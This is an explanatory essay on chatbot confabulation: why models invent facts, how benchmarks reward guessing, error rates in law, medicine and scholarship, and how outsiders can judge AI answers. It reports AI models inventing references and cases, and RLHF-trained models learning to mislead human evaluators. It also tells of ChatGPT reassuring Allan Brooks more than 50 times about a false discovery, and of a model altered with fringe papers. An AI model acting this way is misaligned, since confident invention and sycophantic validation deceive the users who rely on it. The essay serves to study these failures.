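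## Confabulation: what it is, why models do it and how often it happens in expert fields

Even when a user has expressed no opinion, a chatbot can mislead them by making up an answer. This is called confabulation, which means stating something specific, plausible and false as if it were known. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude described an investment fund that traded on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it didn't know.

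The term "confabulation" comes from neuropsychology, where it means the false accounts that patients with brain damage give to fill gaps in their memory, without intending to deceive. Healthy people also confabulate when pressed for an answer. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026), a non-expert answered questions in nine subjects from memory. When asked about the Roth IRA, an American retirement account, this person invented a 15% tax on withdrawals but used financial terms correctly.

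Confabulation differs from lying, ordinary error and sycophancy in where the falsehood comes from. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot when her town's library opened, and it ends up giving the wrong year. If it had no information about the library and made up a plausible year, it confabulated. If it repeated a misprint from a guidebook in its training data, it made an ordinary error. If it first gave the right year but switched to hers when she objected, it was sycophantic. To lie, it would have had to give a false year to deceive her. Confabulation and ordinary error look the same to the reader, so researchers who count false statements usually count both.

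"Hallucination" is a more common word than "confabulation" and covers much more. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers on hallucination from five leading conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Other papers also use the word for faulty reasoning, departures from a source document and answers that express doubt. Of 24 authors who responded to a survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said they had done so in their own work.

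Kim and colleagues propose a test that divides confident errors into two types. They ask a model the same question in different words and with different settings. If it ever gets the answer right, they call the original mistake a semantic illusion. The name comes from a trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many people answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's. If the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt, they call the mistake a confabulation, because the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it.

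Among the mistakes of two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, 62% were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations in this narrow sense. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. A question no longer counted as a confabulation if a model answered "I don't know" to even one wording of it, so the models may not have admitted ignorance reliably, but they could often do so when instructed to.

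Other researchers define confabulation differently. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulations as arbitrary answers that may change from one attempt to the next, while Kim and colleagues also include cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. The broader definition used here covers all of these cases, including semantic illusions, because a person who receives a false answer is no better off if another wording would have produced a true one.

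### Why rare facts lead to invented ones

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the behaviour to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text. It can learn spelling because the same patterns recur in thousands of words, but no pattern connects a person to a birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

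How often a model invents such facts depends on how many of them appear only once in its training text. The reasoning goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. For a birdwatcher, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly the share of past sightings that were of species seen only once. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about 20% of further questions of the same kind will concern birthdays the model has never seen. Almost any date it gives for these people will be wrong, so Kalai and colleagues expect a model at this stage to confabulate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because so many texts mention it.

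The exact result includes some corrections. Let *s* be the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else, and *N* the number of training examples. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate for birthdays is no lower than:

*s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

Here 364 is the number of wrong dates for each person, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from actual frequencies. If *s* is 20%, *N* is 100 million and δ is zero, the minimum is about 18%.

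This is a special case of a more general result, that writing true statements is harder than recognizing them. Kalai and colleagues imagine using a model to sort an equal mix of true statements and random false ones by accepting those it gives a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when sorting. A model that knows nothing about someone's birthday gives all 365 dates the same low probability, so it rejects them all, including the true one. It therefore gets the true half of the mix wrong. That is an error rate of 50% when sorting, which implies about 100% when writing, and a date picked at random is indeed almost certain to be wrong. A model that sorts well, as most do with spelling, may make hardly any errors when writing.

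None of this makes confabulation inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list, and returned "I don't know" for every other question, would never confabulate. But it would be very bad at predicting text, which is what the first stage of training rewards.

The account explains invented references less well. Researchers list their publications on web pages and other people cite them, so most papers should appear several times in the training text. In their newer paper, Kalai and colleagues suggest that models invent references because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

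### Why tests reward guessing

The second stage of training, which includes RLHF, removes many of these errors and could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests that developers use to compare models reward guessing instead. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

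Their remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is the confidence the tester wants a model to have before it answers. A guess then earns *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. The table shows the average score for a guess with a 60% chance of being right and for one with a 95% chance.

| Required confidence (*t*) | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score at 60% | Average score at 95% |
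|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants in their film experiments according to the rule in the second row. Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors would do serious harm.

They tested the argument on 4,326 factual questions with a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With GPT-5, the safeguard reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but it also reduced right answers from 49% to 42%. The safer version therefore looks worse on the usual scoring, which counts only right answers. If each wrong answer loses one point, the safeguard raises the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude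 Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

The experiment shows that ordinary scores can discourage developers from adopting a safeguard, but it doesn't measure how much confabulation those scores have caused. Better scoring may not be enough. Even when told in the question that a wrong answer would lose them the equivalent of three or nine points, all four models without the safeguard guessed so often that they would have scored higher by never answering. Their estimates of their own accuracy were apparently wrong, and a clear incentive doesn't correct such errors by itself.

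Other research suggests that training models to get right answers can make them guess more. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a study by Kirichenko and colleagues in which training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer when they should.

### References in scholarship

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up all 69,557 in three scholarly databases. The models worked without web search, and many were small, such as GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral Small 3. The share of references that failed the check was 26.6% in language technology and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science and 50.1% in structural engineering.

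These figures exaggerate how often the models invented a publication. Naser scored each reference from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a real work and counted anything below 80 as a failure. But 58.3% of the failures scored between 65 and 79. Another model searched the web for a sample of 75 of these and found that 71 were real. Accepting all references in this range lowers the overall failure rate from about 42% to 17%. Only 6% of the failures, or about 2.5% of all the references, resembled no known work. So most of the failures were garbled versions of real references, which fits Kalai and colleagues' suggestion that models store titles unreliably.

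The differences between fields also suggest that models do worse where they have seen less text. Papers on AI are plentiful and free online, while structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals. All ten models failed more often when asked for "recent and influential" references than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with an overall gap of 19 percentage points. Classic papers have had more time to be mentioned elsewhere, and some recent papers may have appeared after the training data ended.

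Failure rates for individual models ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini improved on the older GPT-4o-mini, which failed on 45.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, which failed on 48.8%. Comparing several models is a useful check, because a false title can be invented in countless ways and models seldom invent the same one. A title that only one model produced matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% for titles that at least three models produced.

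### Law

Early confabulation rates in law were high. Lou and Shin cite a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which public chatbots confabulated on 58% (GPT-4) to 88% (Llama 2) of questions about US federal court cases. Specialized legal research tools retrieve documents before they answer, which should reduce confabulation, but Magesh and colleagues still found rates of 17% to 33% (cited in Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026, *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*).

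Choi and colleagues had three models from 2024 and early 2025 (GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus) answer 21 essay questions from the Japanese bar exam. A law graduate checked every reference in the 189 answers and found that 14.8% of the 2,575 references to laws were false, compared with 66.9% of the 441 references to precedents. If legal texts repeat the details of particular judgments less often than the main statutes, that rarity may explain the difference.

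A lower rate of false references doesn't always mean better answers. Without examples or other help, 34.7% of o3's references were false, compared with 11.7% of GPT-4o's. But o3 gave 681 references and GPT-4o gave 103, and experts gave o3's answers an average score of 29.8 out of 100, compared with 16.2 for GPT-4o's. Supplying example answers and the text of the relevant laws reduced o3's rate of false references to 22.8%.

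Invented cases also reach the courts. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. Lou and Shin note that confabulations appeared even in filings by prominent law firms as recently as April 2026. The tracker's total doesn't measure how often models confabulate, because it could rise if more lawyers used AI or more judges checked citations, even if the models were improving.

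### Medicine

Medicine has no comparable overall rate. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review, included 21 sources, but only five had tested models or ways to make models more reliable. The sources differed so much in their methods and definitions that the review did not combine their results.

Linardon and colleagues, cited by Naser, found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. The model was least reliable on the conditions that a doctor might most need to look up. These rates don't measure how often a chatbot's clinical advice is wrong, because it may recommend the right treatment but invent the supporting paper, or cite a real paper but misstate the dose.

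### What had changed by late 2026

The best models have become much more willing to decline to answer. The testing company Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions from many fields. Its main index, which runs from −100 to 100, rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and doesn't penalize declining. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate. *Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) explains this as the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In June 2026, the rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 36% for its Claude Opus 4.8. By November, according to Voss, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 4.2%, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly.

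A rate of 4.2% does not mean that 4.2% of the model's answers are wrong. The percentages below are rough estimates from the published figures, assuming that each wrong answer cancels one right answer in the index. The last two columns compare the models under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 56 | 2 | 42 | 54 | 50 |
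| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 | −54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-5.5 answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave nearly 20 times as many wrong answers. This comparison is approximate because the figures for GPT-5.5 come from earlier in the year. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers of any model in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, but it answered more than a fifth of the questions wrongly. Someone who can check each answer might reasonably prefer it, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be safer for someone who can't.

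Confabulation has therefore fallen sharply in some models but has not disappeared, and a model that knows more does not necessarily confabulate less. The improvement fits the argument about incentives, since developers can raise a model's score on this index by teaching it to decline to answer, but it doesn't prove the argument, because Google may have had other reasons to reduce wrong answers.

### False premises

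If a question assumes something false, any direct answer has to be invented. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models 200 invented names of microbe species and let them answer "NA" if a species was unknown. The models treated the species as real in 33.6% of 11,399 responses. The rate was highest for the small Llama 3.2 3B, at 92%, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5 and 0.5% for GPT-5-nano.

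GPT-5-nano did much worse in Naser's audit, where 23.3% of its references failed the check. The tasks are very different, but part of the reason may be that the microbe question included a way to decline, while Naser simply asked for references. The microbe result alone doesn't show that a model can tell real species from false ones, because a model that answered "NA" to every name would have scored perfectly.

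Nobody in the microbe test claimed to believe that the species existed. When the false premise is the user's own opinion, sycophancy and confabulation can combine. Suppose a tenant wrongly believes that landlords in her area must return a deposit within seven days, and asks a chatbot for a court decision that confirms it. A sycophantic chatbot accepts the rule because she has stated it. If it also confabulates, it may support the rule with an invented decision, complete with names, a date and a quotation.

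Sycophancy and confabulation together may well be worse than either alone. Experiments by Rathje and colleagues suggested that one-sided facts change people's beliefs more than validation does. A chatbot that invents facts can keep supplying them for a belief that has no support, whereas one that selects only true facts will run out. If the chatbot would have produced a court decision whether or not the tenant's rule exists, that decision is no evidence for the rule, just as examples chosen to fit a user's guess are no evidence for the guess.

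Lou and Shin consider this the most worrying and probably the most likely outcome for people who go to court without a lawyer, but they did not measure how often it happens. Standard legal tests would not reveal it, because experts have already removed irrelevant details and mistaken assumptions from the questions. People without legal training also leave out facts that matter. Lou and Shin cite research by Yang and colleagues in which models filled in missing information with their own assumptions, without mentioning it, 41.1% of the time.

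Scientists face a similar risk when they ask a chatbot to comment on their interpretation of a result. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that the chatbot's tendency to agree adds to the researcher's confirmation bias. A biologist who asks why a gene causes resistance to a drug has already assumed that it does, and may receive a detailed mechanism for an effect that doesn't exist. It would be safer to ask whether the gene has any known effect on resistance, and to add that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer.

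## Why an outsider cannot easily judge a chatbot's answer

People often ask a chatbot about things they don't understand, so they lack the knowledge to check its answer. Novices have the same problem with human experts. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe without becoming an expert. He traces the problem to Plato, whose Socrates wondered whether a man could tell a real doctor from an impostor.

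In Goldman's account, an expert has an unusually large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. He calls a statement esoteric for people who cannot tell whether it is true and exoteric for those who can. Suppose a surveyor tells a homeowner that a crack in her wall is harmless, while a chatbot tells her that the foundations are sinking. She can see that the crack is wider at the top, so that statement is exoteric for her, but a statement about what the crack's shape implies about the foundations is esoteric. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence she might use to decide which to believe: the arguments each side offers, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

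### Arguments and fluency

The homeowner can't assess the arguments directly, because she lacks the specialist knowledge to check their premises or to tell how strongly they support the conclusion. But she can observe how each side argues. If the surveyor answers every point against him and his opponent can't do the same, Goldman thinks she has some reason to believe that the surveyor knows more. Quick, smooth replies may also suggest that someone has thought about the objections before, but Goldman considers this a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can reply that way without knowing the subject.

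A chatbot weakens it further, because it replies to any objection within seconds and in good prose, whether or not the reply is right. If the homeowner asks it to defend the surveyor's view instead, it will probably do that fluently too. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) found that users overestimate the reliability of chatbots and are swayed by coherence and expressions of certainty. Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help much. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* (Bittel) describes a study in which people and four language models judged their own ability at tasks such as answering trivia questions and predicting Academy Award winners. Both tended to be overconfident, and the models appeared unaware of their mistakes.

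### When agreement counts as evidence

The homeowner could ask a second chatbot. Whether its agreement should reassure her depends on how it came to agree. Let *H* be the claim that the foundations are sinking, *X* the event that the first chatbot endorses it, and *Y* the event that the second one does. Goldman shows that the two endorsements together should multiply her odds on *H* by:

[*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

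The left-hand ratio is the evidence from the first chatbot alone. The right-hand ratio compares how often the second chatbot agrees with the first when the first is right with how often it agrees when the first is wrong. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes. They agree with him equally often whether he is right or wrong, so the ratio is one, and a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own statement.

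Suppose the homeowner starts with even odds, and the first chatbot endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. The table shows what she should believe after a second chatbot agrees.

| Second chatbot | Agrees when the first is right | Agrees when the first is wrong | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not consulted | – | – | 80% |
| Independent | 80% | 20% | 94% |
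| Shares some of the first one's errors | 90% | 60% | 86% |
| Shares all of them | 90% | 90% | 80% |

Models trained on much the same text are likely to share some errors. Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher, tested this by inventing a disease called bixonimania and posting reports about it on a preprint server, where papers appear before peer review. Chatbots began to mention the disease as if it existed, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. A patient who asked several chatbots might have taken their agreement as confirmation, though their answers all came from the same hoax.

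Agreement between models is more useful when they make different mistakes. Naser's audit found that a reference was usually real if at least three models had produced it, because models seldom invent the same title. An outsider needs to know whether the models would make the same mistakes, but she often can't tell from their answers.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that agreement without independence can still have value, for instance when people choose well whom to follow. If a thousand patients each investigated several doctors before trusting one, and most chose the same doctor, their agreement would be some evidence in his favour, even if they now repeat everything he says. This gives little reason to trust the agreement of two chatbots that learned from the same web pages, since neither chose the pages for their accuracy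 in the way a careful patient chooses a doctor.

### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as agreement by other experts, because a university or professional body certifies people who have mastered what it considers fundamental. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is its score on a test. But a person who passes a surveying exam has usually also looked at walls, asked clients questions and learned when to admit doubt. A model may pass the exam without being able to do those things. Lou and Shin made a similar criticism of legal tests.

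An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of studies of new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The homeowner can ask whether the surveyor also sells repairs. The chatbot's developer has no particular stake in sinking foundations, but it gains from her approval. A sycophantic chatbot is therefore biased towards whatever she already seems to think, and people are poor at noticing a bias in their own favour.

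Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer whose predictions repeatedly come true must know something, even if onlookers don't know how she makes them. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about engines can see whether a car starts after a mechanic repairs it. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they can also place some trust in the people those experts train and recommend.

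A chatbot's users can keep a similar record, but they need a long one. A chatbot that is wrong one time in 20 still has about a 21% chance of giving 30 right answers in a row. The record also has to cover the right kind of question. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic, while the other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which people would expect to be easier. If a user correctly gives the first model only arithmetic, it gets everything right. But if she concludes that the second can do all mathematics and gives it ten questions of each of the three kinds, it gets a third of them wrong. The second model is at least as good on every question, but she is worse off with it because she misjudges where it fails.

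Vafa and colleagues also collected 18,972 judgements from people who saw how a model had answered one question and then estimated its chances on another. From these, they predicted where people would rely on various models. When mistakes were costly, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones, because people became overconfident in them after brief exposure. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but users still have to guess where the remaining ones are.

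Goldman concludes that there is cause for "neither elation nor gloom", since novices sometimes have good evidence but often don't. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic and argues for giving up the problem as he posed it. But the homeowner still has to decide whether to pay for repairs, so she has to give more weight to one side.

### Gell-Mann amnesia

Experts can also test a source in their own field and adjust how much they trust it on other subjects. The novelist Michael Crichton claimed that they fail to do so. In his speech *Why Speculate* (2002), he described a reader who finds a newspaper article on his own subject full of mistakes, then turns the page and trusts the paper's reporting on foreign affairs. Crichton called this Gell-Mann amnesia after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, with whom he had discussed it.

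Crichton offered no study to support his observation, and its premise may be wrong. *Is the Gell-Mann effect overrated?* reports a different experience, in which leading newspapers were not so unreliable on familiar subjects. Trusting a source more in another field can also be reasonable, because its reliability may differ between fields. In Naser's audit, for example, chatbots' references were much less reliable in structural engineering than in AI. An engineer who assumed that the models were equally bad everywhere would be too pessimistic about their references on AI. An AI researcher who finds few errors in her own field may make the more dangerous mistake of concluding that the models are just as good at engineering.

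Nobody seems to have measured Gell-Mann amnesia directly for chatbots. The closest experiment is in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026). In it, 240 people used a simulated AI for grammar checking (30% accurate), travel planning (60%) and questions about images (90%). They repeatedly estimated its accuracy and chose whether to accept its answer or rely on themselves.

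People who finished one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher. If the same holds for bad experiences, someone whose estimate fell by 30 points during grammar checking would start travel planning only about 10 points lower, which would be a partial form of the amnesia Crichton described. But Crichton complained that readers carry over too little, whereas Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to start each task afresh and so regard any carry-over as a mistake. The right amount depends on how closely a system's accuracy in one field predicts its accuracy in another. The tasks were also unrelated to the participants' professions, so the experiment can't compare a person's own field with others.

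Within each task, people changed their estimates only about half as much as Bayes' rule required. Vafa and colleagues similarly found that, for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's expectations about the other. Some users also say that obvious failures don't reduce their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49% of participants said that encounters with confabulation had left their trust unchanged, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% described a significant loss. One participant trusted a chatbot completely when a mistake wouldn't matter, and 70–80% when it would. Considering the stakes is a sensible way to decide how much to check, but they don't affect how accurate an answer is.

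A direct test would give lawyers and doctors the same legal and medical answers, with the same number of errors in each set. Each group would first mark the answers in its own field and then estimate the error rate in the other. If the lawyers found that 30% of the legal answers were wrong but estimated that only 5% of the medical answers were, they would show the amnesia Crichton described.

### Can people detect wrong answers?

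Training can make errors harder to find. Wen and colleagues, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), trained older models on human approval and then asked people to judge the answers within a few minutes. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and 18 for computer programs. Some of the faulty programs were harder to read and still passed people's simple tests. People given an hour would presumably have caught more errors.

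In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt in line with the internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. So part of the problem is that chatbots' usual explanations don't convey this internal confidence well, which developers could do something about.

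Expertise helps people judge a chatbot's answer, but experts can still be misled. In a trial described by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions for one group and gave the other group error-free ones. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions, and those who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because both groups had access to AI, the difference doesn't show that flawed suggestions were worse than no AI.

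In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) had scientists evaluate answers about papers they had written. One question concerned the first trials of an array of 185 microphones. The model developer on the team saw that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. The scientist also saw that the answer got the sequence of tests wrong, and knew that most of the lessons about improving the array had come from a test it didn't mention. This is only one example, and a model developer is not a typical layperson. Even the scientists overlooked some subtle confabulations and faulty citations until the researchers gave them a list of 20 kinds of error to look for.

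Outsiders find it particularly hard to tell established science from fringe science, because both use the same vocabulary. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, set up two altered versions of ChatGPT through its ordinary web interface. They gave one version ten papers on gravitational waves and the other ten papers on the fine-structure constant, a number that physicists can measure but not yet explain. The papers came from viXra, an online archive for work outside the mainstream, and took about ten hours per subject to choose. The researchers told both versions to treat the papers as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work and not to cite them. Two physicists then marked the answers out of ten.

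| Question | Ordinary ChatGPT | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| Can a deeper law of physics explain the fine-structure constant? | 6 and 10 | 1 and 1 |
| Can the Madelung constant, a number used in describing crystals, express it? | 7 and 8 | 0 and 0 |
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 and 9 | 1 and 0 |

The altered answers were fluent and detailed. Collins and colleagues see no reason to think non-specialists would find them unconvincing, though they didn't show them to any. Ordinary ChatGPT did quite well, so the experiment gives no reason to reject mainstream answers. It does show that someone with modest skills can make the same model produce bad answers, and a user might not know which version she was using.

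In another test, Collins and colleagues asked several unaltered chatbots to write up the discovery of a black hole as heavy as 1,000 suns merging with a neutron star as heavy as 10 suns. Neutron stars can't be heavier than about 2.5 suns, but only one or two of the chatbots flagged the problem. None flagged that the detector couldn't have identified so heavy a black hole. A reader would have needed to know some astrophysics to see that the discovery was impossible.

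### The case of Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours over three weeks in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT and came to believe that he had made a major mathematical discovery. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reconstructed the conversation for the New York Times in *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (2025). Brooks was 47, had no history of mental illness, and had used ChatGPT before for everyday questions.

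Brooks began by asking ChatGPT to explain pi, after his son showed him a video about its digits. He added some thoughts about mathematics and time, which the chatbot praised as insightful. Over the following days, the chatbot developed them into a supposed new theory of numbers and named it. It then told him that the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and that simulations had confirmed this. It urged him to warn the authorities, and he wrote to security specialists and government agencies, but hardly anyone replied.

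Brooks questioned the discovery, asking ChatGPT more than 50 times whether it was real, and each time it reassured him. Goldman's formula explains why the repeated reassurance didn't help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one amateur theory in 10,000 is a real breakthrough, and that a chatbot endorses nearly all the real ones and half of the others. A first endorsement raises the chance that the theory is real to about one in 5,000. If the chatbot then repeats itself whether or not the theory is real, the next 49 endorsements don't change that chance, though to Brooks each may have felt like another successful check.

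He also couldn't assess the mathematics, and ChatGPT's good record on everyday questions didn't show that it was reliable on new theories. The experts' silence was ambiguous, because busy people ignore unsolicited letters whether the ideas in them are right or wrong.

Brooks described the situation to Google's Gemini, which told him that the chance of the discovery being real was extremely low. When he confronted ChatGPT, it eventually admitted that the story was false. Starting a new conversation may have mattered more than switching to another company's chatbot. When the reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue Brooks's original conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. Apparently, when a long conversation has treated a theory as established, a model continues to do so.

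### Checks for a supposed breakthrough

Brooks's experience was common enough that a researcher writing as eggsyntax published a guide for people in his position, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025). Its warning signs include a long conversation or a chatbot with memory switched on, no previous research in the field, a lot of new terminology, and assurances from the chatbot that the user's scepticism shows that the idea is valid. The guide then proposes three checks.

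The quickest check is to give a written summary to a leading model that has never seen the idea, preferably from a new account. The user should decide beforehand how much weight to give the verdict. The guide suggests asking whether the work is valid and new, whether the mathematics is correct, and whether the author may have been fooled. It also suggests presenting the work as someone else's, because models tend to validate what users present as their own. The guide warns against taking a critical verdict back to the original chatbot, which may well explain it away.

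The next check is to state a specific, quantitative hypothesis, record in advance what it predicts, and run an experiment that could prove it wrong. If the idea survives, the last step is to write it up as briefly and clearly as possible, link to the data, and politely ask others for criticism. Eggsyntax concedes that the experimental step doesn't quite apply to pure mathematics. But anyone could have tested whether Brooks's theory could break encryption. He could have asked a friend to encrypt a sentence with standard software, then tried to read it without the key.

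Some readers objected that the guide describes science too narrowly. Scientists also build instruments, collect observations without a hypothesis, and find simpler explanations for known facts. One reader suggested instead asking people whether they know the current state of the field and have done the work needed to make their idea useful to others. That is closer to how scientists judge each other, but an outsider may not be able to tell how much she doesn't know. Eggsyntax replied that listing exceptions would give people who have been fooled an easy excuse to skip the test.

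Another reader doubted that anyone capable of original research could be fooled like this, and thought language models were useful only for easy or imprecise tasks, or for work the user could have done anyway. Eggsyntax replied that this view was too strong, citing papers in which human judges who didn't know where ideas came from rated those from language models as highly as people's, or higher. This makes it harder for an outsider to judge a claimed discovery, because a chatbot's help in producing it is not enough reason to dismiss it.

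A more serious objection is that the quickest check relies on the kind of program that caused the trouble. One reader tried the suggested prompt on his own draft essay about ageing as a trade-off for protection against cancer, which he described as crank-flavoured. Gemini 2.5 Pro called it masterful. Claude Opus 4.1 gave it 7 out of 10 for validity but only 2 for novelty, which he thought was closest to his own verdict. Eggsyntax then planned to stop recommending Gemini. The prompt might also lead a model to reject sound work, since it includes a warning that people have been fooled into believing they are doing research. The guide gives no figures for how often the prompt catches false breakthroughs or rejects real ones. Testing it on accepted and refuted papers too recent for the model to have seen would provide them.

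A warning also doesn't always work on the person who needs it. One reader recognized his own project in the list of signs and felt humiliated, but he half convinced himself that the guide didn't apply to him and carried on. He eventually decided to prepare the work for peer review, because reviewers would at least have to read it.

### What anyone can check, and where it stops

Defenders of chatbots can reply that outsiders can check most answers instead of judging them by reading. Someone who asks for a formula to add up a column of expenses can try it on three numbers, and someone who receives a reference can look it up. These checks make an esoteric answer exoteric, as the eclipse did for the people of Santa Fe, and they often take less than a minute.

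Running a program shows only that it works on the cases the user tried. Suppose a landlord has a chatbot write a program that calculates interest on late rent. It gives the right result for March, but it may go wrong in a leap year or apply a rate that the law doesn't allow. To choose tests that would reveal such errors, he has to know what could go wrong, which is part of what an expert knows. Mathematics has an unusually strong check in Lean, but Lean checks only a proof of the statement that someone has written in its formal language. A person who can't read that language has to trust someone else that the formal statement matches the one she cares about.

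Looking up a citation will expose an invented paper, but it helps less when the paper exists. Meiklejohn notes in *Science at LLM Speed* that a real paper can still be misunderstood, quoted out of context or used to support more than its experiment showed. Even an accurate citation can lead to a false claim. For example, anyone who looked up bixonimania while the reports were online would have found papers describing it.

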